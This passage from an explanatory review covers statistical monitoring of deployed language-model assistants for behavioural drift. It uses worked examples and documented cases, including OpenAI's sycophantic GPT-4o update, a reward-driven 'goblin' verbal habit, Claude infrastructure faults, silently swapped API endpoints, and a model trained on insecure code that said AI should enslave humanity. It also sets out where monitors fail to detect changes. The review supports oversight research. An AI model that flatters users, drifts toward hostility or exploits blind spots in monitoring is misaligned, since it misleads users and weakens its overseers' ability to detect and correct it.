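Henzinger and colleagues defend the assumption about the start by arguing that a system that has run for a long time will have settled into its long-run distribution. This is reasonable for a bank with a stable policy. But for an assistant, a new settling period begins with each new model version or rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions the company gives the model), and the company most needs the monitor during these periods.

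The most serious problem is the assumption of a fixed source, which the frequency monitors share. A process is *stationary* if its probabilities are the same at every time, which excludes behavioural drift by definition. A monitor that assumes stationarity would treat the rise from 5% to 8% as chance variation and average it into a single estimate. After 110 days, that estimate would be 5.27%, with an interval that contains neither rate. Some changing systems don't have a long-run rate to estimate. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* gives the example of alternating blocks of zeros and ones, each twice as long as the last, in which the share of ones never settles but keeps swinging between one third and two thirds.

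Stationarity is still useful as a hypothesis that data can refute. Suppose the company computes one confidence sequence for the 10,000 replies before a software update and another for the 10,000 replies after it. If the observed shares are 5% and 8%, the variance-based intervals are about 4.0% to 6.0% and 6.8% to 9.2%, which don't overlap. If each sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, an unchanged average rate would produce such a gap at most 10% of the time, and usually far less often. The company could split the data this way because it knew the date of the update; without a known date, it needs the methods for repeated testing and change detection.

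### Monitors for systems that change

The same research group has also built fairness monitors that allow for change over time. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) consider a bank whose lending changes its customers' credit scores. A borrower who repays gains a point and one who defaults loses a point, so each group's average score changes as the bank lends. The monitor estimates the current gap between the two groups' averages.

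The monitor uses a *change function*, which gives the effect of each observed event on the mean. In a group of *N* people, one repayment raises the average score by 1/*N*. The monitor can calculate every change since the start, so it only has to estimate the starting value. It subtracts the accumulated change from each observation, averages the results, and adds the total change back.

Suppose, for example, that a coin's probability of heads rises by 0.01 after each head and falls by 0.01 after each tail, and the first three tosses are heads, heads and tails. The accumulated changes before the tosses are 0, 0.01 and 0.02. With heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, subtracting these changes from the outcomes leaves 1, 0.99 and −0.02. Their average, 0.657, estimates the starting probability, and adding 0.02 gives an estimate of 0.677 for the third toss. Three tosses are far too few for a good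 estimate, but the estimator is unbiased, and its error bound shrinks with more tosses even though the probability keeps changing.

For the support assistant, a change function would have to specify how much each reply, or each customer's reaction, raises the probability of flattery in the next reply, and no one knows this. If a provider replaces the underlying model without announcement, there may be no observed event to attach the change to. The monitor is only pointwise sound, and it takes the size of each change as given, whereas in drift detection that size is unknown. Henzinger and colleagues list relaxing this requirement to know the size of each change as future work.

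*Alignment Monitoring* instead estimates only the average rate so far. Its intervals are uniformly sound provided that the scores lie in a known range and the probability of each outcome is fixed, given the history, before the outcome occurs. That probability may depend on the whole history and change at every step, so the method does not require a Markov chain, a mixing time or stationarity. A language model's replies meet both conditions about as well as any real system could.

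Like any average over a whole run, the monitor's estimate responds slowly to change. After 100 days at 5% and ten at 8%, it would report an average rate of about 5.3%, plus or minus 0.1. This is correct, and it rules out a constant rate of 5%, but it doesn't show that the current rate is 8% or when the change happened.

### A deployment as a dependent process

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) models the deployment directly instead of adapting a model built for banks. Each completed interaction is a triple *X*ₜ = (*P*ₜ, *R*ₜ, *U*ₜ), where *P*ₜ is the prompt with its context, *R*ₜ is the reply, and *U*ₜ is any subsequent feedback from the user, a software tool or the environment. The reply is a random draw from a distribution *Q*ₜ that depends on the prompt and all earlier interactions. *Q*ₜ reflects everything that shapes a reply, including the model,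 its sampling settings and the document retrieval system. The subscript *t* allows this distribution to change over time.

Many statistical guarantees assume data are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. Xie argues that this is hard to justify for a deployed model because users adapt to earlier replies, retrieved documents change, tools create feedback loops and providers update models. A customer who got an evasive answer about a refund will phrase the next question differently, so even the prompts depend on the assistant's earlier replies.

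No monitor can estimate the distribution of entire conversations, so Xie reduces each interaction to a score *S*ₜ, calculated from the current triple and the history. The simplest case is a behaviour score, but other scores could measure whether a reply agrees with the retrieved documents or whether a human corrected it. Xie recommends basing the score on the observable record and treating the model's internal activity as optional, because many companies can't access it. Confidence sequences and change detectors can then process the resulting stream of numbers.

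The article is a discussion piece and contains no new theorem or experiment. Its formulation is so general that it guarantees nothing by itself, because if *Q*ₜ may change arbitrarily at every step, past scores carry no information about the next one. But the guarantee in *Alignment Monitoring* allows the same kind of dependence, so a company can combine the two to make a valid statement about the average score of a real deployment so far, without assuming that its customers behave as a Markov chain. To say that the assistant has changed, the company also needs a reference period and a rule for comparing later scores with it.

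Xie's notation also separates two causes of a rising score. Suppose the assistant flatters in 4% of its replies to ordinary questions and 14% of its replies to complaints, and complaints make up 10% of the traffic. The overall rate is 5%. If a faulty product pushes complaints up to 40% of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 8%, even though the assistant answers each kind of question as before. Only the prompts *P*ₜ have changed, not *Q*ₜ. A monitor that stores only the scores cannot distinguish this from an assistant that has become more flattering. If it also stores the type of question, it can compare the rate for complaints alone over time.

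## What behavioural drift is, and documented cases

### Changed questions and changed answers

A flood of complaints can raise an assistant's flattery rate without any behavioural drift, because drift concerns comparable inputs. To state this exactly, sort the inputs into types, such as personal and technical questions. Let *w*ₜ(*x*) be the share of inputs at time *t* that are of type *x*, and let *q*ₜ(*s* | *x*) be the probability that a reply to such an input gets the score *s*. The probability that a reply picked at random from all the traffic gets the score *s* is then

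*f*ₜ(*s*) = Σₓ *w*ₜ(*x*) · *q*ₜ(*s* | *x*)

A monitor that stores only the scores can estimate *f*ₜ but neither of its parts. Drift shows up as a change in *q*ₜ for at least one type of input.

Suppose the support assistant flatters in 15% of its replies to personal questions ("did I overreact to the driver?") and in 3% of its replies to technical ones. Personal questions then rise from one sixth of the traffic to five twelfths.

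| Type of question | Replies a day, before | Of these, flattering | Replies a day, after | Of these, flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal (15% flattering) | 1,667 | 250 | 4,167 | 625 |
| Technical (3% flattering) | 8,333 | 250 | 5,833 | 175 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 10,000 | 800 (8%) |

The total rises from 5% to 8% although the assistant has not changed. Real traffic does shift in this direction. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier.

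A change in the assistant could also produce a total of 8%, if personal questions stayed at one sixth of the traffic and the flattery rate on them rose from 15% to 33%. Changes in the assistant and in the traffic can also cancel out. If the rate on personal questions doubles to 30% while their share of the traffic falls to 7.4%, the total stays at 5%, and a monitor that tracks only the total would miss both changes.

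One way to separate them is to keep a *stratified rate*, which is a separate rate for each type of question. In the table, those rates stay at 15% and 3%. If the company wants a single number, it can apply the old mix of questions to the new rates, which gives 1/6 × 15% + 5/6 × 3% = 5%, the same as before. Separate rates are less precise because each is measured on fewer replies. If the judge scores 200 replies a day at random, only about 33 of them answer personal questions at first, and a rate of 15% measured on 33 replies has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Scoring 100 replies of each type instead reduces the margin to 7 points. The method also depends on how the company defines the types. If customers' personal questions shift from late parcels to bereavements, the "personal" rate may rise even though the assistant would answer each question as it did before.

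Often the traffic and the assistant's behaviour change together. Suppose personal questions rise to a quarter of the traffic and the flattery rate on them rises to 23%, so the total is again 8%. Changing the traffic first in the calculation attributes 1 point of the rise to traffic and 2 to the assistant, while changing the rate first attributes about 1.7 to traffic and 1.3 to the assistant. Neither split is more correct, so it is better to report the flattery rate for each type of question.

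The other way is to use *fixed probes* instead of users' questions. These are prompts that the company sends at regular intervals, always in the same words and in a new conversation. A set of fixed probes keeps *w*ₜ constant, so a lasting change in the scores must come from the system or the judge. But probes cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, and several of the faults described below occurred only in long sessions, in one product, or in a small share of requests.

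### Where a change can start

The probability *q*ₜ combines two steps. The system draws a reply *r* from its distribution *Q*ₜ, and the judge then gives that reply the score *s* with some probability *J*ₜ:

*q*ₜ(*s* | *x*) = Σᵣ *Q*ₜ(*r* | *x*) · *J*ₜ(*s* | *x*, *r*)

Only a change in *Q*ₜ is behavioural drift. A new version of the judge can change the scores of identical replies, so a company has to check the judge separately.

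| What changes | Invented example | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Users and their questions | More customers ask for personal advice | *w*ₜ |
| The model's weights (the numbers that training sets) | The provider trains the model further on users' ratings | *Q*ₜ |
| The system prompt and settings | The company adds "be warm" to the instructions | *Q*ₜ |
| Retrieval and tools | Someone rewrites the help pages that the assistant quotes | *Q*ₜ |
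| Serving software | A fault sends some requests to the wrong servers | *Q*ₜ |
| The judge | The company switches to a newer grading model | *J*ₜ |

Four of the six causes affect *Q*ₜ, and the company can't distinguish them using scores alone. To find the cause, it needs records of which model version, prompt, documents and software produced each reply. Some of these records exist only at the provider.

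The causes can also affect one another. An assistant that has become more flattering may attract more personal questions. The change in *Q*ₜ would then cause a change in *w*ₜ, and correcting for the mix of traffic would remove part of the effect of the change in *Q*ₜ.

Kaplan (2026) uses a narrower definition in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. There, *disposition drift* is any change in a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests and accepting shutdown. Kaplan is mainly concerned with changes to the weights, such as when a provider updates a model without changing its name, or when a model is trained further for a specialized task. Such training can affect behaviour well outside the task. In one study that Kaplan reviews, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave hostile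 answers to unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humanity.

The wider definition is more useful for a company with a deployed assistant, because its customers receive replies from the whole system. Under this definition, deliberate changes are also drift, whether they are harmful or welcome. If the company makes the assistant warmer on purpose, for example, the assistant's behaviour has drifted from the old baseline.

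### What does not count as drift

Drift and rule violations can each occur without the other. An assistant that reveals a customer's address has broken a serious rule, but it may have had the same tiny probability of doing so since its first day. An odd reply to an odd input isn't drift either. If a customer asks for a toast praising their own cooking, the assistant will write a flattering reply, just as it would have last month.

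A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions without having drifted. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, the number of different answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. Nicholson calls this variability "baseline behavioural drift", but in statistical terms it is the noise against which a monitor has to detect drift. The measure also counts any difference in wording, so it does little to show whether a trait such as flattery varies.

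A model's behaviour can also change over the course of one conversation without any drift. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion or believed in conspiracies. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often later, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it increasingly often until near the end. These changes matter for users, but the inputs at the fourth and eighteenth turns are not comparable, because the model has read a much longer conversation by the eighteenth. Drift would be a change in the pattern itself from one month's conversations to the next.

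The hardest distinction is between a change in behaviour and a loss of capability, and it was central to the first widely discussed case. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In one test, the models were told to think step by step about whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

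Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to the prime test. They found that all 500 numbers in it were prime, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". When the two researchers tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. They point out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that a model with a capability may not display it in response to a particular prompt.

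GPT-4's accuracy of 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June was measured on 500 primes and 500 composites, so an imbalance between the two doesn't explain the drop. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 over the same period. The June version had stopped writing out the steps it was asked for, and it called nearly every number composite, which is right about half the time on a balanced set. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version got only 59.6% right and the June version 51.0%, so most of the drop came from the June version no longer following that instruction.

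This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's (2023) conclusion that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that behaviour had changed on certain prompts and slightly different ones were needed to bring out the capability. A company whose software contains the old prompt gets worse answers whether the capability is lost or only the behaviour has changed, but it may be able to fix a change in behaviour by rewriting the prompt.

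In the same study, Chen and colleagues also found changes that don't concern capability. GPT-4 had become less likely to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys. According to *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*, a news summary of the study, GPT-4 gave helpful replies to 5% of the sensitive questions in June, down from March, while GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8%.

The researchers found these changes by putting the same questions to both dated versions, which OpenAI still offered. That comparison covers only two points in time and doesn't show what happened between them. *ChatLog* (2023) sampled more often, sending the same 1,000 questions to GPT-3.5 three times a day under a model name that OpenAI kept updating. Chen and colleagues note that most of the shifts *ChatLog* found on common benchmarks were below 5%. A model's behaviour can evidently change a lot on one task while changing little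 on most others.

### Changes that came from training

The closest real counterpart to the flattering support assistant is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025. The new version pandered to users by flattering them, but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday the behaviour was clearly wrong. The company changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

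OpenAI had made several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard behavioural tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. That group seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts.

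An A/B test compares many replies statistically, as proponents of statistical monitoring recommend. It failed here because it measured users' ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. A more flattering model may therefore score better, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A direct score for flattery might have revealed the problem before the release. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and began adding such tests to its release process afterwards.

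OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, over several months, its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and no sensible rule would forbid it. The increase also did not show up as a falling test score or an unusual training measurement. OpenAI found it because users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, which led the company to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked to include the word in the check.

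The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 produced a bigger one. This time, OpenAI broke the figures down by personality setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a playful system prompt. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy reply contained about 78 times as many mentions as a reply in the other settings. Stratifying the rate this way led the company to the cause. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them.

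The habit also appeared outside the Nerdy setting. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks that later training can spread such a habit when it reuses the model's own outputs as examples.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. On the figures above, moving all Nerdy users to other settings would cut the overall rate by about two thirds without any change to the weights. A monitor of that rate would show a large improvement, although the model still had the habit. The next model, GPT-5.5, never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

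### Changes that left the weights alone

A model's behaviour can change without further training. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three technical faults that Anthropic eventually found. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

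The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of that model's requests. Most users saw normal answers, so user reports contradicted one another.

Claude's performance problems initially looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problems went undetected for weeks. Anthropic reported on 12 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and deployed mitigations.

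A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is very hard to detect from an average. If a similar fault hit the support assistant and made every misrouted reply flattering, the overall rate would rise only from 5% to 5.8%. If each request had the same independent chance of being misrouted, 100 fixed probes would have a 45% chance of missing the faulty servers. Separate rates for each group of servers would reveal the fault much sooner, but only Anthropic and its cloud partners could have computed them.

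Users complained again in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make the assistant faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released software meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it at every later turn of the session, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
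- On 16 April, it added limits on the length of replies to the system prompt, which made the model's programming worse. It removed them on 20 April.

At first, the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither Anthropic's staff nor its tests reproduced the problems. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the length limits, but one test in a broader set that the company ran during the investigation showed a 3% drop. Human and automated code reviews did not catch the reasoning bug, and neither did several kinds of software test.

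Fixed probes can miss changes like these three. None of them affected Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, so daily probes through the API would not have detected them. Probes sent through Claude Code itself, each in a new session, would still have missed the reasoning bug, because it appeared only after an hour's break within a session.

Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates.

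### One name, several systems

Outsiders usually learn about a change only if the provider announces it or someone repeats a test. The benchmark Spiral-Bench tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's launch, in conversations with a simulated user. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues reran 14 of the scenarios under the same model name. A fixed version of GPT-5 graded both sets of replies for four negative behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four positive ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help.

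In August, negative behaviour was about ten times as common as positive behaviour. In October, positive behaviour was more common by a similar factor. GPT-4o behaved about the same in both rounds of the same tests, so the grading or the simulated user is unlikely to have caused the reversal. Fourteen conversations are too few to measure the rates precisely, but chance is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. The study doesn't establish what OpenAI changed, though Kaplan points out that OpenAI can direct the same model name to updated versions.

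The study also compared the API with the ChatGPT website, where research assistants entered the messages by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website. It suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. OpenAI's documentation presents these API models as a way to evaluate the chat product, so a monitor that used them could produce stable results that don't reflect how GPT-4o behaves on the website.

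Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes on a larger scale. They searched for prompts on which a model, at the lowest temperature, sometimes begins its answer with one word and sometimes with another. Even a small change to the model tends to make it favour one of the two words. They checked 53 commercial endpoints (each a particular model served by a particular provider) every day for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8 of them. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, larger model. The method detects changes of any kind, so the other seven endpoints may or may not have behaved differently in ways that users would notice.

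*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) provides the most detailed recent record. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot configurations rated 40 actions of US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms twice a day, each time in a new temporary chat. The ratings of presidential actions ran from −5 to +5, and each came with a confidence level and a short comment. Three of the services changed during the month, and their interfaces showed little or no sign of it.

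Mistral's chatbot changed on 27 September, when the company moved the account to a new version of its product. The main sign visible to the user was a new name for the "incognito" mode. The chatbot's average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 to 90 characters, and its average confidence in its ratings of these actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a scale of 1 to 5. On both measures, every daily value after the switch was outside the range of daily values before it.

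Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour changed back and forth. When asked each day for its knowledge cutoff date, it usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026. On those six days, its comments were 16% longer and it gave twice as many actions a score of 0. On one day in the middle of this period, it answered January again and its comments returned to their normal length. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but these answers let Vasilyev sort the days without looking at the ratings, which strengthens the evidence. A plausible explanation is that Anthropic served a different model or configuration under the same name on those six days.

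Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor, Opus 5.5. At maximum effort, 14.3% of scores were zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before the release. The cause is unknown. The comments were as long as usual, and neither the knowledge date the model gave nor Anthropic's published system prompt had changed. Vasilyev chose the five days after looking at the data, which exaggerates the contrast, so he also compared all the days before the release with all the days after it. In that comparison, 11 of the 12 measures still differed at the 5% level.

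Single answers would not have revealed these changes, because two answers to the same prompt on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average in the ratings of presidential actions.

Apart from these abrupt changes, Vasilyev found little drift. For the four configurations other than Mistral's, the average difference between ratings of the same action grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap between them increased from 1 day to 25. Ratings from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than ratings from the same day, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the items each day but used the same order for both of that day's runs. This is a warning to anyone designing probes, because shuffling the items appears to have affected the ratings about as much as waiting more than three weeks did.

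Two longer studies cited by Vasilyev also found gradual changes. Cen and colleagues questioned twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season and found both slow drift and sudden steps, some of which matched no known update. Nogueira and colleagues questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude weekly for 36 weeks. The political answers moved slightly to the right, often when a new model came out, and the models hedged more over time.

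## Which measurements can reveal drift

Monitoring reply length would have detected the change in Mistral's chatbot but missed the one in Claude Opus 5. Whether a monitor detects drift depends heavily on what it measures, and cost and access limit what it can measure.

### Judge scores on live replies

The support company already uses the most direct measurement. A judge scores a sample of replies to real customers, and the monitor tracks the average score. The company needs only its own logs. If one score costs $0.0003, scoring 200 replies a day costs about $22 a year, and scoring all 10,000 daily replies costs about $1,100 a year.

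Live scores cover the questions customers ask, including odd ones no tester would think of. But they shift when the mix of questions changes, and they cover only the traits the company chose to score.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a catalogue of measurement failures in AI systems, lists several signals of this kind of drift that don't need a judge, such as reply length, similarity to earlier replies, and customer satisfaction. It also notes that monitoring error rates doesn't help, and that detection usually takes between a day and several weeks. Satisfaction is a risky signal for flattery in particular, because users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic model.

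An average can stay the same while the replies change a great deal. Suppose the judge grades flattery from 0 to 1, and at first every reply scores 0.5. Later, half the replies score 0 and half score 1. The average is still 0.5, even though half the replies are now shameless flattery.

Tracking the variance as well would reveal this change, because the variance rises from 0 to 0.25, but it would miss others. If half the replies score 0.25 and half score 0.75, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.0625. Both figures stay the same if the scores shift so that three quarters of the replies score 0.5, one eighth score 0 and one eighth score 1, although one customer in eight now gets the most flattering kind of reply. A monitor can detect only changes that affect the statistics it computes. Counting the replies in each of several score bands would reveal both changes, but it gives the company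 more numbers to watch.

Averaging over traits can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested models on seven dimensions of alignment before and after harmful training. The overall score did not change, even though the scores for self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly shifted.

### Scores on fixed probes

Anyone who can send prompts to a system can use fixed probes. Kaplan's later experiments used 30 basic questions for each of those two dimensions, with six paraphrases of each, or 180 probes per dimension. Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so the 180 replies contain less information than replies to 180 unrelated questions would, and Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit.

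The cost of a test depends on how many probes it needs and how often it runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company that depends on one model could easily afford that, but tracking hundreds of models this way would be expensive.

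Because the prompts stay the same, a monitor can also compare answers one prompt at a time. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a statistic for this:

*D* = the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

An outcome is a type of response, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a human. If an assistant starts refusing 10 questions it used to answer and answering 10 it used to refuse, its refusal rate stays the same, but *D* counts all 20 changes. *D* misses changes in the content of an answer when the outcome stays the same, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately.

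When replies are partly random, *D* is above zero even if nothing has changed. If a system flatters in 5% of its replies to each probe, two independent replies to the same probe will differ on flattery 9.5% of the time. If the rate rises to 8%, an old and a new reply will differ 12.2% of the time. The monitor has to compare 12.2% with 9.5%, so someone must first measure how often the unchanged system's replies to the same probe differ. Kaplan notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this in their 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

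### Embeddings of replies

An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A monitor can average the lists from a baseline period and measure how far the lists for recent replies are from that average. This requires only the text of the replies, and small embedding models need so little computation that they can run on an ordinary processor.

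Embeddings can respond to changes that nobody thought to score, such as a new topic or tone. They also respond to changes that don't matter, and because the individual numbers have no plain meaning, an alarm doesn't show what changed. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for users of closed models, addresses this with *anchors*, descriptions of worrying patterns that users can write themselves. The detector reports which anchor a prompt matched, which makes alarms easier to interpret, but users again have to anticipate the problem.

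### Testing whether the model is the same

Other tests check whether the same model is still producing the replies, without measuring traits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of replies from an API with a reference sample, which can come from published model weights or from the same API at an earlier date.

Their test measures the similarity of two replies by the number of positions at which they have the same token. "You can return it" and "you may return it" match at three of four positions, counting each word as a token. For each prompt, let *a* be the average similarity between two reference replies, *b* the average between two API replies, and *c* the average between one of each. The statistic is

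*a* + *b* − 2*c*

averaged over the prompts. If both samples come from the same distribution, its expected value is 0. To judge whether an observed value is too large to be chance, the test shuffles the replies between the two samples many times and recalculates the statistic.

In simulations, the test used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts and about ten replies to each. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, it detected watermarking and *quantization* (storing weights with fewer digits to save money) with a median probability of 77.4%.

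Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11 as differing from Meta's published weights. Some of the differences were large. The Llama 3 8B model served by Perplexity was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Token probabilities

A sampled reply shows which tokens the model picked, but not how probable the alternatives were. If a reply has a 5% chance of beginning with "Great", measuring that probability to within 0.4 percentage points takes about 10,000 replies. An API that returns token probabilities gives it directly, apart from small fluctuations caused by the hardware and by other requests the server is processing.

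In log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They repeat the request, average the values for each token, and compare the averages with earlier ones.

They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. In the table, accuracy is the probability that the statistic is higher when the original model is compared with an altered version than when it is compared with itself, so guessing would score 0.5. Costs are for one test an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

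| Test | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Model equality testing does worse here than in the simulations by Gao and colleagues, probably because many of the changes to the models were very small. Some were a single step of further training on one conversation.

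The main limitation of log-probability tracking is access. On OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned token probabilities. Providers can also add restrictions. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests more expensive.

The later border-input method from Chauvin and colleagues, which found the 8 changes on 53 endpoints, needs only the output itself. It uses prompts for which a model's two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by *d* and the temperature is *T*, then, ignoring all other tokens, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability

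1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

If a model is choosing between two tokens with equal logits, each has a probability of 50%. If a small change to the model then puts one logit 0.01 above the other, that token's probability rises only to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at 0.001. At the lower temperature, a few samples are enough to show that the other token has stopped appearing.

The researchers look for such prompts by trying many very short ones three times each. They then sample five suitable prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later test takes three samples of each prompt. Hourly testing this way costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices and has an accuracy of 0.9. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature 0, costs $67 a year and has an accuracy of 0.88. The researchers found suitable prompts for about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

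### A changed model and changed behaviour

Many harmless technical changes set off these tests. Suppose a provider moves a model to different chips. Calculations round slightly differently and some wording changes, but the assistant still flatters in 5% of its replies. An alarm would be correct, because the distribution of replies has changed, but the rate of flattery has not.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities on 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. In one, the text of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider split text into tokens. The causes of the others are mostly unknown. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

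Gao and colleagues allowed for one harmless change, a difference in numerical precision. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at two common precisions and flagged it only if it differed from both. The same approach could cover other known variants, but an outsider rarely has a list of them.

Even a large statistical distance between models is only a rough guide to how differently they behave. On programming problems, where Gao and colleagues could also measure accuracy, the distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in their difference in accuracy. In several cases, the distance was large even though both endpoints did equally badly, because they gave different wrong answers.

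Behaviour can also change without setting off the tests. If the support company rewrites its own system prompt, a test that sends "x" directly to the provider's API will not detect the change. If the provider shortens replies by adjusting when they end, the first token may stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues present their one-token test as a cheap first alarm that prompts more thorough testing. For the support company, that testing would mean running its fixed probes and having the judge score the answers. The company would still need regular judge scores to catch changes that the one-token test misses.

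### Readings of internal activations

Anyone who runs a language model can monitor it without reading its replies, by measuring its *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait and then measure how far the activations have moved along it. *Nautilus Compass* describes persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy and harmful intent, as the state of the art.

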